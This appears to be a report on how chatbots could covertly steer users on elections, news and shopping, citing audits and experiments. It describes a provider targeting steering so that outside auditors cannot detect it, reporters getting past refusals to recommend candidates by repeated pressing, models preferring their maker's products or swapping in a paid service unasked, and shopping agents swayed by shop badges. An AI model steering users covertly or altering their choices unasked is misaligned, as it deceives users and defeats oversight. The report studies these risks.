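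Labels that reveal only who wrote a message seem to do little. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports that the messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, and that most participants believed the label. Knowing that a machine wrote an argument gives people no reason to think it one-sided. The "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment disclosed a motive, but they had no statistically significant effect on choices either.

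In both warning experiments, people read the warning immediately before one short conversation, so neither experiment tested whether people would still heed it after seeing it every day for a year. A provider that secretly steers its chatbot has no reason to display an effective warning, so schools, journalists or regulators would have to supply it. They could teach people to be more suspicious, but they couldn't tell them which answers to distrust.

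### Can outsiders catch hidden persuasion?

Hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes or leaves out, so in principle outsiders can find it. To influence millions of people, a provider would have to change many answers, and any user could save one. Crude or general steering will therefore probably come to light, as it did when Grok brought up South Africa in reply to a question about baseball. Users in the eight-week study also grew slightly more suspicious of the steered assistant.

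The argument is much weaker for a narrow campaign. The assistant in that study mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. Someone who read 1,000 of those conversations would have found about 34 mentions, mostly reasonable in context, and would have had no reason to count them. A provider could make detection even harder by steering only some users. Suppose it increases the share of answers that make a certain recommendation from 50% to 75%, but only for undecided voters, who make up 2% of its users. Across all accounts, the share rises only to 50.5%. An auditor who sampled accounts at random would need about 157,000 answers in each group to detect the change. An auditor who suspected that undecided voters were the target, and could question the chatbot from their accounts, would need about 55 in each group.

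The provider can run that smaller test at any time, because it has the conversation logs, the users' settings and its own earlier models. Outsiders have to persuade people to donate their conversations or ask questions from their own accounts, as the Princeton researchers did. Those volunteers may not include the users the provider chose to steer. If nobody saved the earlier answers, outsiders may also have no way to check a later suspicion.

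## What could steered answers do to free elections?

Steered answers could make an election less free even if every ballot stayed secret and was counted correctly. A provider could covertly persuade voters, keep some people from voting by giving them wrong information about how to vote, or leave candidates and issues out of its answers. Tests around recent elections have found chatbots giving wrong dates and lopsided voting advice, but these look like errors rather than steering.

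### What a free election requires

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most of the world's countries, protects the right to vote. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 25* (1996) interprets that right to mean that voters should be able to form their opinions independently, free of violence, threats, inducement or "manipulative interference of any kind". The comment does not define manipulation, but it also protects the right to campaign and to publish political material, so an assistant that openly argues for a candidate does not breach the standard just by being persuasive. Secretly instructing an assistant to favour that candidate would be much harder to defend.

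Under the comment, states should also punish abusive interference with registration or voting. Giving one party's supporters a false deadline would be a clear example.

The committee also requires a secret ballot, secure ballot boxes and a count that candidates or their agents can watch, and a chatbot affects none of these. A provider may still learn which way many of its users intend to vote, because they tell its assistant. The comment protects people from being forced to reveal this, but these users do so voluntarily.

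The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, calls for equality of opportunity for parties and candidates in its *Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2002). The Code treats this mainly as a duty of neutrality for state authorities. A government that pressed an AI provider to favour the ruling party would breach that duty. A provider acting on its own could do the same damage to equality between candidates without clearly breaking a rule addressed to states. General Comment 25 accepts limits on campaign spending because disproportionate spending for one side can distort an election. Favourable answers from a popular assistant might help a candidate more than a large advertising budget, at no cost to the campaign.

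### Persuading people who ask for advice

The experiments described earlier suggest that people who ask a chatbot how to vote are more exposed to persuasion than other users. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys that found 10% to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, though many of them may only want a date or an explanation.

Most large providers' chatbots decline to recommend candidates, at least at first. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes how NPR tested this before the November elections. NPR reporters posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion rights, an independent concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative opposed to gun regulations. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI about races from governor to state assembly.

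All five chatbots refused the first request. NPR got around most refusals by saying the voter was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to consider. Grok wrote "I can't and won't tell you whom to vote for", then answered a follow-up question with "a simple, quick list". None of the chatbots gave the independent a list, although a list would probably have the most influence on a voter without a party.

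OpenAI replied that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's lists reflected the criteria in the prompts, and that it had recently updated Claude's instructions on voting advice. SpaceX, which now runs Grok, did not respond.

The lists matched the invented voters' stated preferences, so the trial is not evidence that the chatbots favoured a party. It does show that a refusal policy gives limited protection. A provider that altered the lists would reach people who had asked for names and pressed until they got some.

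### Keeping people from voting

Chatbots used to be very unreliable about voting procedures. In a 2024 test by election experts, about half of their answers were inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Meta's Llama 2 said that Californians could vote by text message. PBS reported that four of the five chatbots wrongly said people in Nevada could no longer register to vote in the last weeks before Election Day.

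Newer models do better, but some still make serious mistakes. In June 2026, three researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, asked six models 20 questions about each of ten US states, in both English and Spanish (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Fifteen were ordinary questions on subjects such as registration, identification and postal voting. The models gave outdated or false information in 12% of their English answers to these questions and 18% of their Spanish ones. Meta's Muse Spark twice put Election Day on 4 November, a day late.

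The other five questions had false or misleading premises, for example about tampering with voter rolls. The models usually refuted these premises, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time.

These results probably overstate the national error rate because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developers' interfaces.

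A study of seven chatbots found a similar rate in October. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and Bot Mutiny summarises the results. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones for one congressional district in Michigan.

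Anthropic objected that the researchers had collected some answers through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared these answers with those on Claude's website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Error rates vary widely across other studies. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in January and February, after finding error rates of 8.2% and 6.9% the previous autumn. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that a Forum AI study found a factual error in nearly 36% of election answers. The choice of chatbots explains part of the difference, because States United tested only OpenAI's and Google's products, and those companies'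 models were also the most accurate in the June test. States United also asked about routine matters in three states, whereas Forum AI's study covered a wide range of news topics.

Errors that affect both parties' supporters equally take away people's votes without necessarily changing the winner. They can still harm some groups of voters more than others. General Comment 25 says that information about voting should be available in minority languages, but every model in the June test was less reliable in Spanish.

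Deliberate deception could be aimed at one side. In the invented election from earlier, 4 million of the 10 million voters use one assistant. Suppose that 5% of them ask it when or how to vote, that half of these people support candidate A, and that the assistant gives only A's supporters a false deadline. If one in ten of them then fails to vote, A loses

4,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 10,000 votes.

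The margin also changes by 10,000, half as much as if these voters had switched candidates.

A false deadline would be a reckless way to steer an election, because it would appear in 100,000 conversations and anyone could check it against an official website. Leaving out a necessary step would be safer for the provider. In the June test, 16% of the English answers were correct on the main point but incomplete or unclear. The researchers defined these as answers that could lead a voter to miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. With so many accidental omissions, an outsider would struggle to identify the deliberate ones.

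### Deciding which candidates voters hear about

A chatbot can also hurt candidates by not mentioning them. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where many parties compete and voters have long used online questionnaires to choose between them. Before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested voting advice from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. It gave them profiles of typical voters for each party in parliament, 200 per party (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*). It compared the chatbots' advice with the results of two established questionnaires, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which match a voter's answers on about 30 policy questions to the parties' positions.

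Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' own announcement, *AP warns* (2025), reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. One chatbot did so more than 80% of the time. Accounts of the test name 11 parties. If each had the same number of profiles, an accurate adviser would have put one of these two first in at most 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%, of cases.

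The University of Amsterdam (2025) reported that four parties, including the Christian Democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, almost never appeared, even when a profile matched their positions perfectly. The liberal parties D66 and VVD barely appeared.

The authority said that the bias was not deliberate and resulted from how chatbots work, according to The Jakarta Post (2025). Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model may pick whichever party seems a safe choice for a voter's end of the political spectrum, and may fail to distinguish between parties with similar views. This explanation is incomplete, since the chatbots also recommended surprisingly often JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage.

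Even unintended bias of this kind could affect who governs. The major parties had all ruled out an alliance with the PVV, which led the polls, so The Jakarta Post expected the second-placed party to provide the prime minister. A chatbot that sent centrist voters to GroenLinks-PvdA could have influenced the race for second place without moving anyone from left to right.

Small parties may suffer most in local elections. In a later test by the authority for the 2026 municipal elections, less than 1% of five chatbots' recommendations named a specific local party, according to Beeble, a software company's blog. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the Dutch lower house, a minister warned that voting aids built on language models also remain unreliable, even with very strict instructions. A regional broadcaster had reported that one such aid recommended parties that were not standing.

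American chatbots often leave out candidates when voters ask who is running. States United found that 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about races for governor omitted at least one declared candidate. Arizona, which had at least nine candidates and was still accepting new ones, accounted for most of the omissions. Yamil Velez, one of the researchers behind the eight-week experiment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal. Campaigns that write pages for chatbots are trying to gain this advantage.

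A provider can quickly change what voters see. Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of States United's study, Google's AI search began replacing its written answers about elections with lists of links. Before the change, 55.6% of its answers mentioned a state's official election website, but none of the lists did. Spot checks suggested questions on other subjects still got written answers. Withholding a summary may be a sensible precaution, and nothing suggests Google meant to help a party. But the same control would let a provider give full answers about one candidate and a list of links about another.

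### How this differs from a partisan newspaper

Voters have always had biased advisers. General Comment 25 protects a press that can comment on politics without censorship, and a newspaper is free to campaign for a party. Its readers usually know which side it supports, and many buy it for that reason. They all get the same edition, so a candidate the paper attacks can read the article and reply.

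A general-purpose assistant reaches people who weren't looking for political advice. ChatGPT's users include supporters of every party who came for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet, while many of a partisan newspaper's readers already agree with it. If the provider hides the assistant's slant, users cannot allow for it as a newspaper's readers can.

Opposing campaigns also cannot add a reply beneath what the assistant tells each voter. OpenAI's ban on political advertisements keeps paid propaganda out of ChatGPT, but it also prevents a candidate from buying space there to correct a misleading answer. Users can ask for the other side's case, which a newspaper cannot supply on demand, but the same provider controls that answer too.

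### What limits the damage

Few voters rely on a single assistant. They also hear from relatives, journalists and campaigns, and they can consult a rival chatbot. Grok and GPT named opposite parties when pressed to choose in US races, so their influence might partly cancel out, but only if their audiences were similar in size and political views or users compared several assistants. Competition also does not guarantee variety. In the Dutch test, the same two parties dominated the advice from four companies' products.

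Strong party loyalties also limit the damage in prominent contests. They help less in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and in multi-party systems, where a voter can switch to a party with similar views without changing any political opinion.

Chatbots can also make voters better informed. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that most people will not spend hours researching their options at a county clerk's office. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University in Germany, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people using a voting questionnaire sometimes click at random when they do not understand a statement, but a chatbot can explain it. In Zhu's research, participants without a university degree were more likely to enjoy the chatbot and feel better informed. Before Germany's 2025 election, another team built Wahl.Chat, which relies on party manifestos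 and flags when a party has not addressed a user's question. It has fewer openings for hidden influence than an assistant that searches the whole web, but one of its makers acknowledges that users can still push it towards a biased answer.

D66 won the most votes in the Dutch election, ahead of the parties that chatbots favoured, although it had barely appeared in the chatbots' advice. It might have done better or worse if voters had not consulted them.

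These tests were designed to record answers, not votes, so none shows that a provider changed an election result by steering its chatbot. Such an effect is hard to prove because the secret ballot prevents researchers from matching a person's conversations to their vote. If a provider steered users in only some districts, researchers could compare the results there with those elsewhere, but they would first have to find out which districts those were.

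## What could steered answers do to a free press?

A free press needs editors who decide for themselves what to publish, enough income to pay for reporting, and a way to reach readers. Chatbots can damage all three without anyone steering them. Most of the documented harm occurs because chatbots answer questions with news outlets' reporting, so fewer readers visit the outlets themselves. A provider could also deliberately favour or suppress particular outlets, but there is much less evidence of that.

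### Which outlets get cited

AI companies do not publish the full rules their chatbots use to rank the pages they retrieve. A publisher can use robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may open, to ask these companies to stay away, but it cannot force them to comply.

These choices can almost remove a major news organisation from chatbots' answers. In a 14-day audit, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Grok 4 attributed its answers to BBC articles 28.5% of the time, GPT-5 0.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never. These differences are more likely to come from the BBC's own restrictions than from bias against it. The BBC blocks AI companies' software and has threatened legal action against Perplexity, so the chatbots that comply would cite it least. These chatbots often still answer correctly by using other sites that repeat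 the original reporting.

News outlets in general are not prominent among chatbots' sources. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the web interfaces that ordinary users see. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of all citations, and hardly any of them were news outlets. Wikipedia ranked first, and government sites received a third of the citations within this group. Many of the questions were about general knowledge, such as who the first US president was, so chatbots would probably cite news sites more often when asked about recent events.

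About 16% of the pages that the researchers could read were written by AI, according to a detection program. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true figures may be higher. The program made no mistakes on 200 texts by human authors, but it missed 31.4% of articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the real share would be

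16% ÷ (1 − 0.314) ≈ 23%.

AI-written pages can be accurate, and some of these were on government sites or those of established newspapers such as the Times of India. But they compete with reporting that costs far more to produce. Allaham and Diakopoulos also cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI companies' software more often than misinformation sites do. So each newspaper that blocks this software to protect its income leaves a little more room for worse sources, including the propaganda sites described earlier.

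Any provider that tries to favour good sources has to decide which ones are good. *NewsBench* scores the sources in a chatbot's answer by type, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and by whether a state controls the outlet. It counts Al Jazeera as state-controlled, along with Russia's RT and China's Xinhua, but not the BBC or the American broadcaster NPR. Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, says it is editorially independent. *NewsBench* only evaluates answers, but if a provider ranked sources by similar rules, this classification could determine how many of its users saw Al Jazeera's reporting. If the provider published its rules, Al Jazeera could at least dispute the classification.

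### Does a licence buy a place in the answer?

By April 2026, rights holders and AI companies had made about 280 content licensing deals, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). OpenAI has agreements with the Financial Times, Le Monde and the German publisher Axel Springer, among others. Its deal with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, is the largest in journalism. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) values the deal at more than $250 million over five years, in cash and credits.

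Some evidence suggests that news outlets with licensing deals appear more often in chatbot answers. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools. It reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT used The Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, in more than half of its answers and did not cite the BBC at all. But The Guardian is well known and free to read, so it might have appeared often without a deal. A better test would track how often a chatbot cites an outlet before and after the outlet signs a deal, and compare the change with that for similar outlets without one.

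A licensing deal does not guarantee that a chatbot will credit the publisher correctly. In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the headline, publisher, date and link. The chatbots got more than 60% of the answers wrong, including some about articles from publishers that had licensing deals.

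If a provider ranked an outlet higher because of a deal, readers would probably assume that the provider had chosen the source for its quality. This would resemble an unlabelled advertisement, except that the provider would pay the publisher and also give it prominence as part of the deal. No published deal is known to include a higher rank in exchange for favourable coverage.

### Errors under a newsroom's name

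Being cited can also hurt an outlet if the chatbot gets its reporting wrong. The largest test of such errors is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

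The judges found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. Because the 45% includes sourcing problems, it is not the share of answers that were false. The judges worked for organisations with an interest in the result, but they were well placed to notice when a chatbot had distorted their own reporting.

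The EBU found some improvement since an earlier BBC study, and providers have replaced the models tested in 2025. Newer systems still make mistakes, as the tests before the American midterms showed. Barbara Massing, the head of the German broadcaster DW, argues in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that publishers that aren't properly credited lose the ability to produce high-quality journalism. A reader who never learns where a story came from has no reason to subscribe to the newspaper that uncovered it. If a chatbot names the newspaper but invents a quotation, the reader may blame the newspaper.

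### People who would not have read the article

Chatbots can also bring journalism to a larger audience. They can translate a report, explain an unfamiliar term, or compare how several newspapers covered the same event. This could help people who find the news confusing or don't have time to read several articles. The EBU cites a 2025 Reuters Institute survey in which 7% of people who follow news online, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants to get news. Many newspapers struggle to reach that younger group.

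Chatbots may also give small sites a chance. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, more than three quarters of citations went to sites outside the top 25, and 59% of the cited sites appeared only once. ChatGPT cited nearly 15 pages per answer, more than most people would open after a web search. A local newspaper with the only report on a planning dispute could reach someone who had never heard of the newspaper.

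A correct summary can be as useful to the reader as the article, but the publisher benefits only if the reader clicks, remembers its name or uses a service that pays the publisher. Greater access to current reporting could therefore reduce the money available for future reporting.

### What a summary costs the publisher

The best-known measurement of lost clicks comes from the Pew Research Center, which studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

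Pew did not assign the summaries at random. They appeared more often when users searched with full questions, and some of those users might not have visited a website even without a summary. The study also covered all websites, not just news. Google called the method flawed and said the searches were unrepresentative. In August 2025, its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Google to websites had been relatively stable over the previous year, but Google did not publish the underlying figures.

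Pew's results and Google's claim are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Only 18% of the searches in the study produced a summary. Even if summaries caused the whole difference in clicks, the average click rate across all searches would have been

0.82 × 15% + 0.18 × 8% ≈ 13.7%,

which is about 8% lower than it would have been without summaries. Growth in the number of searches could hide a fall of that size. If half of all searches produced a summary, the average would be 11.5%, and the fall would be 23%. A stable total could also conceal large losses for newspapers, since Reid acknowledged that some sites were gaining visitors while others lost them.

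More recent figures for news sites show a steeper decline. The analytics company Chartbeat found that Google searches brought them about a third fewer visits in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to a January 2026 Reuters Institute report. This comparison may exaggerate the trend, because the US held a presidential election in November 2024. It also does not separate the effect of AI summaries from the effects of other changes to Google's search results or of people reading less news.

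A small fall in visits can make expensive reporting unprofitable. Suppose a Lisbon newspaper spends €20,000 investigating how the city licenses hotels, and earns 5 cents in advertising from each visit. It needs 400,000 visits to cover the cost. If summaries reduce visits by 23% from that level, it earns €15,400 and loses €4,600. Copyright would not usually help, because it protects the newspaper's wording but not the facts it uncovered. The newspaper could still profit by attracting subscribers with the story, but only if enough people knew who had published it.

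### Publishers' complaints and the right to refuse

Publishers had little power to refuse the use of their articles in Google's AI summaries, because Google used the same material for its ordinary search results and blocking its search software would have made their articles very hard to find. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) intervened on 3 June 2026. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI features without ranking them lower in the ordinary results. The same choice covers the training of AI models and services outside search, such as the Gemini assistant.

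The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires Google to attribute publishers' material clearly, explain how it uses that material, and give publishers detailed figures on how people interact with it. These figures could help settle the dispute over lost clicks. Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to comply, although the CMA expects important controls to be available well before then. PPC Land reports that the option to withhold individual pages will take the full nine months.

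The right to refuse may still give a single newspaper little bargaining power. If it withholds its article on hotel licences, Google can write the summary from other newspapers that have repeated the findings, and the newspaper loses its link at the top of the page. Refusing is a stronger threat if many publishers do it or if nobody else has the information. Several publishers told the CMA that they wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, partly to improve their bargaining position, but the CMA was not convinced that more detailed controls were necessary. It has not ordered Google to pay publishers, but says it will consider further measures if needed "to ensure a fair exchange of value".

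Google announced its own opt-out on the day of the British decision and plans to introduce it worldwide. The European Commission, which opened a competition inquiry in December 2025, is considering whether the opt-out is enough. The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a questionnaire that asked publishers whether they would use it and what would influence their decision. Publishers had until 28 August to reply, and their answers could affect the outcome.

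French publishers began complaining soon after AI Overviews reached France on 22 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that a press association asked the national competition authority in August to make Google pay for the summaries. On 29 October, five organisations representing magazines, specialist publications, independent news sites and other online businesses announced a complaint to the Commission. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that their public statement includes no estimate of lost traffic and that they have not published the complaint. The inquiry remains open and could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that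 a separate EU decision in July, on Google's treatment of its own services in search, did not cover AI Overviews.

### Can AI companies influence the newsrooms they pay?

A newspaper that depends on an AI company's money might avoid offending it. For News Corp, the payment is probably too small to have much effect. Spread evenly over five years, $250 million is $50 million a year, about 0.6% of its roughly $8.5 billion annual revenue. A small publisher that lost half its search traffic and replaced the income with licence fees would be in a much weaker position, particularly when the deal came up for renewal.

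Publishers that have deals with AI companies have continued to criticise them. In May 2024, The Atlantic published an article calling its own agreement with OpenAI a "devil's bargain", shortly after the agreement was announced. In 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported on a man whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. Such articles show that a newsroom can still criticise a company that pays its publisher, but they can't show whether editors elsewhere have dropped or softened a story. Alexander Fanta and Ingo Dachwitz examined a similar question in their 2020 study of Google's funding of German news organisations. They found no sign that Google had directly interfered in coverage, but some of the people they interviewed worried about self-censorship.

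How a publisher distributes the money may matter too. Le Monde gives its journalists 25% of the revenue from its AI deals, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data*. This rewards the people who did the reporting, but it also gives them a personal interest in keeping the deals. Researchers could look for an effect on coverage by comparing how newspapers with and without licences wrote about OpenAI before and after the deals began.

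A provider's control over readers could give it more influence over news companies than its payments do. Run for Something's researchers found that chatbots often left out news companies that had sued AI firms. This could be retaliation, but a company that sues is also likely to block AI software, and a provider's lawyers may advise against using that company's articles. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the provider's internal instructions or a case where it dropped a critical newspaper whose pages it could still freely use.

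In the clearest documented case of steering against the press, xAI instructed Grok to assume that some media information is biased. The instruction was about how far to trust journalists, not which outlets to cite. Counting links would not have revealed it, because Grok 4 cited the BBC far more often than its rivals did.

Besides the opt-out, Britain now has a rule against deliberate demotion. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 17 June, obliges Google to rank unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. If Google demoted a newspaper for criticising the company, the newspaper could complain under this rule. The rule would not help a newspaper that lost readers because a fairly ranked summary had already answered their questions, and it does not apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

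## What could steered answers do to fair competition?

Steered answers could let worse or more expensive products win, because sellers would compete for the assistant's recommendation as well as the buyer's money. The companies that run chatbots and large online shops could also favour their own products or shut out rivals' assistants. Researchers have measured large biases in software that shops for people, though most of these seem to be unintended results of training. The same software could also help small sellers find customers.

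### When sellers pay the adviser

Suppose that product A is worth $10 more to a buyer than its price, and product B is worth $9 more. An adviser who works only for the buyer recommends A. If B's seller pays a $2 commission and A's seller pays nothing, an adviser who keeps commissions gains $2 by recommending B, and the buyer ends up $1 worse off than with A. The buyer may never notice, since B is still worth more than it costs.

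An adviser may turn down the commission to keep the buyer's trust. Let w be the amount of commission that the adviser would give up to make the buyer $1 better off. The adviser then ranks products by

score = w × buyer's benefit + commission.

A scores 10w and B scores 9w + 2, so the adviser recommends B whenever w is less than 2. A provider funded by subscriptions may have a high w, but w will be lower if users can't tell good advice from bad.

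A's seller now has a reason to pay too. If the adviser chooses only by commission, A's seller can win back the recommendation by offering $2.50 per sale and raise the price by $2.50 to cover it. The buyer gets the better product again, but the benefit has fallen from $10 to $7.50, which is less than the benefit B offered. B's seller can then raise its own commission. A seller who already charges a low price has the least money to bid with.

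An adviser who gives the buyer some weight limits this. If w is 1, A's seller needs to pay just over $1 to regain the recommendation, but cannot recover that payment by raising the price, because each dollar added to the price lowers A's score by a dollar.

*A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019), by the economists Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor, shows that the effect on buyers depends on how sellers compete. If they compete on price, a favoured seller can charge more because customers will come anyway. If they compete by investing in quality, a seller who expects more customers has more reason to invest, and buyers can end up better off than with an unbiased adviser. The economists' 2014 work reached a similarly mixed conclusion about search engines that own some of the websites they rank. Hotels and household goods compete largely on price, so paid advice about them is more likely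 to harm buyers.

Even an honest assistant can weaken price competition. In the model from *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, an assistant shows each shopper the two products that suit them best. A mid-quality product appears beside a better one for some shoppers and beside a worse one for others. Its seller could attract more of the second group with a lower price, but would then earn less from the first group, so it may keep the price high.

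### Do chatbots favour their own companies?

Self-preferencing is when a platform favours its own products or partners over rivals in what it shows. Qiu and Mei distinguish it from advertising because no outside company pays for it, and they see it as a matter for competition law rather than advertising labels. A chatbot could do it by recommending its provider's maps, cloud storage or shop.

The most detailed measurements come from programming. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, most of them from 2024, by having them write programs that needed an outside service, such as speech recognition or cloud hosting. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all offered suitable services for 15 of the task types. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash preferred Google in eight of them, while most of the other models leaned towards Amazon.

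Other results suggest that this pattern comes from the training data, although it looks like self-preferencing. Meta's Llama also used Google's services more often than Amazon's. DeepSeek's model used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech recognition programs, although DeepSeek gains nothing from Google's sales. OpenAI's models, like the others, rarely used Microsoft's services, even though Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer. Microsoft had 23% of the cloud market but appeared in only 2% of the cloud hosting programs.

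In about 2% of requests that included existing code, the models replaced a service that the programmer had already chosen. One of the researchers had asked Gemini to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free tool for processing speech, and Gemini switched it to a paid Google service. In a test, 87% of participants did not notice such a replacement.

A model's preferences can also depend on the name it is given in the system prompt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to evaluate job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, each linked to one AI model or a rival. The prompt gave the model either its real name or a competitor's. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the model gave the higher rating to whatever was linked to the name in its prompt. Under its real name, GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot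 at 4.77 on a seven-point scale if it ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When the prompt said that GPT-4o was Gemini, it rated the GPT chatbot at 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot at 5.12.

Most of the differences were below a quarter of a point, and telling the models to be neutral hardly reduced them. In a word-association test, GPT-4o strongly favoured its own name on ChatGPT's website but not through the developers' interface, where no prompt stated its identity.

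Neither study shows that a company planned these preferences, and the models they tested are old. But a provider that profits from such a bias has little reason to look for it.

### Software that shops for people

A shopping agent is an assistant that chooses a product for its user and may also buy it. The user may never see the alternatives. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had three models choose among eight products whose positions, prices, ratings and labels were randomly varied. The table shows how one change would affect a product that a model otherwise picks 10% of the time.

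| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose sponsored products, but much more likely to choose products with the shop's own endorsement badge. Allouah and colleagues estimate that a seller with the badge could raise its price by 65% with GPT-4.1, or by 138% with Gemini, without losing sales. A shop could therefore steer another company's agent by giving the badge to its own products, or to those that earn it the most commission. Telling the agents to put price first and ignore position greatly reduced the value of the badge.

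All three models favoured the top row of the page, but they preferred different columns. Claude picked a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. An instruction to ignore position made little difference. When the saving was small, GPT-4.1 also failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time, so a seller who cuts its price slightly may gain no sales.

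Sellers can adapt their product descriptions to these buyers. The researchers gave another model the sales figures for all eight products and had it rewrite one product's description without inventing features. That product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

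When sellers use agents too, a fast reply can count for more than a good offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built largely at Microsoft, in which customers' agents sought offers from the agents of restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time. At the low end, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% in the test where it spread its choices most widely.

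When a search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses and often settled for a poor match. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of better results.

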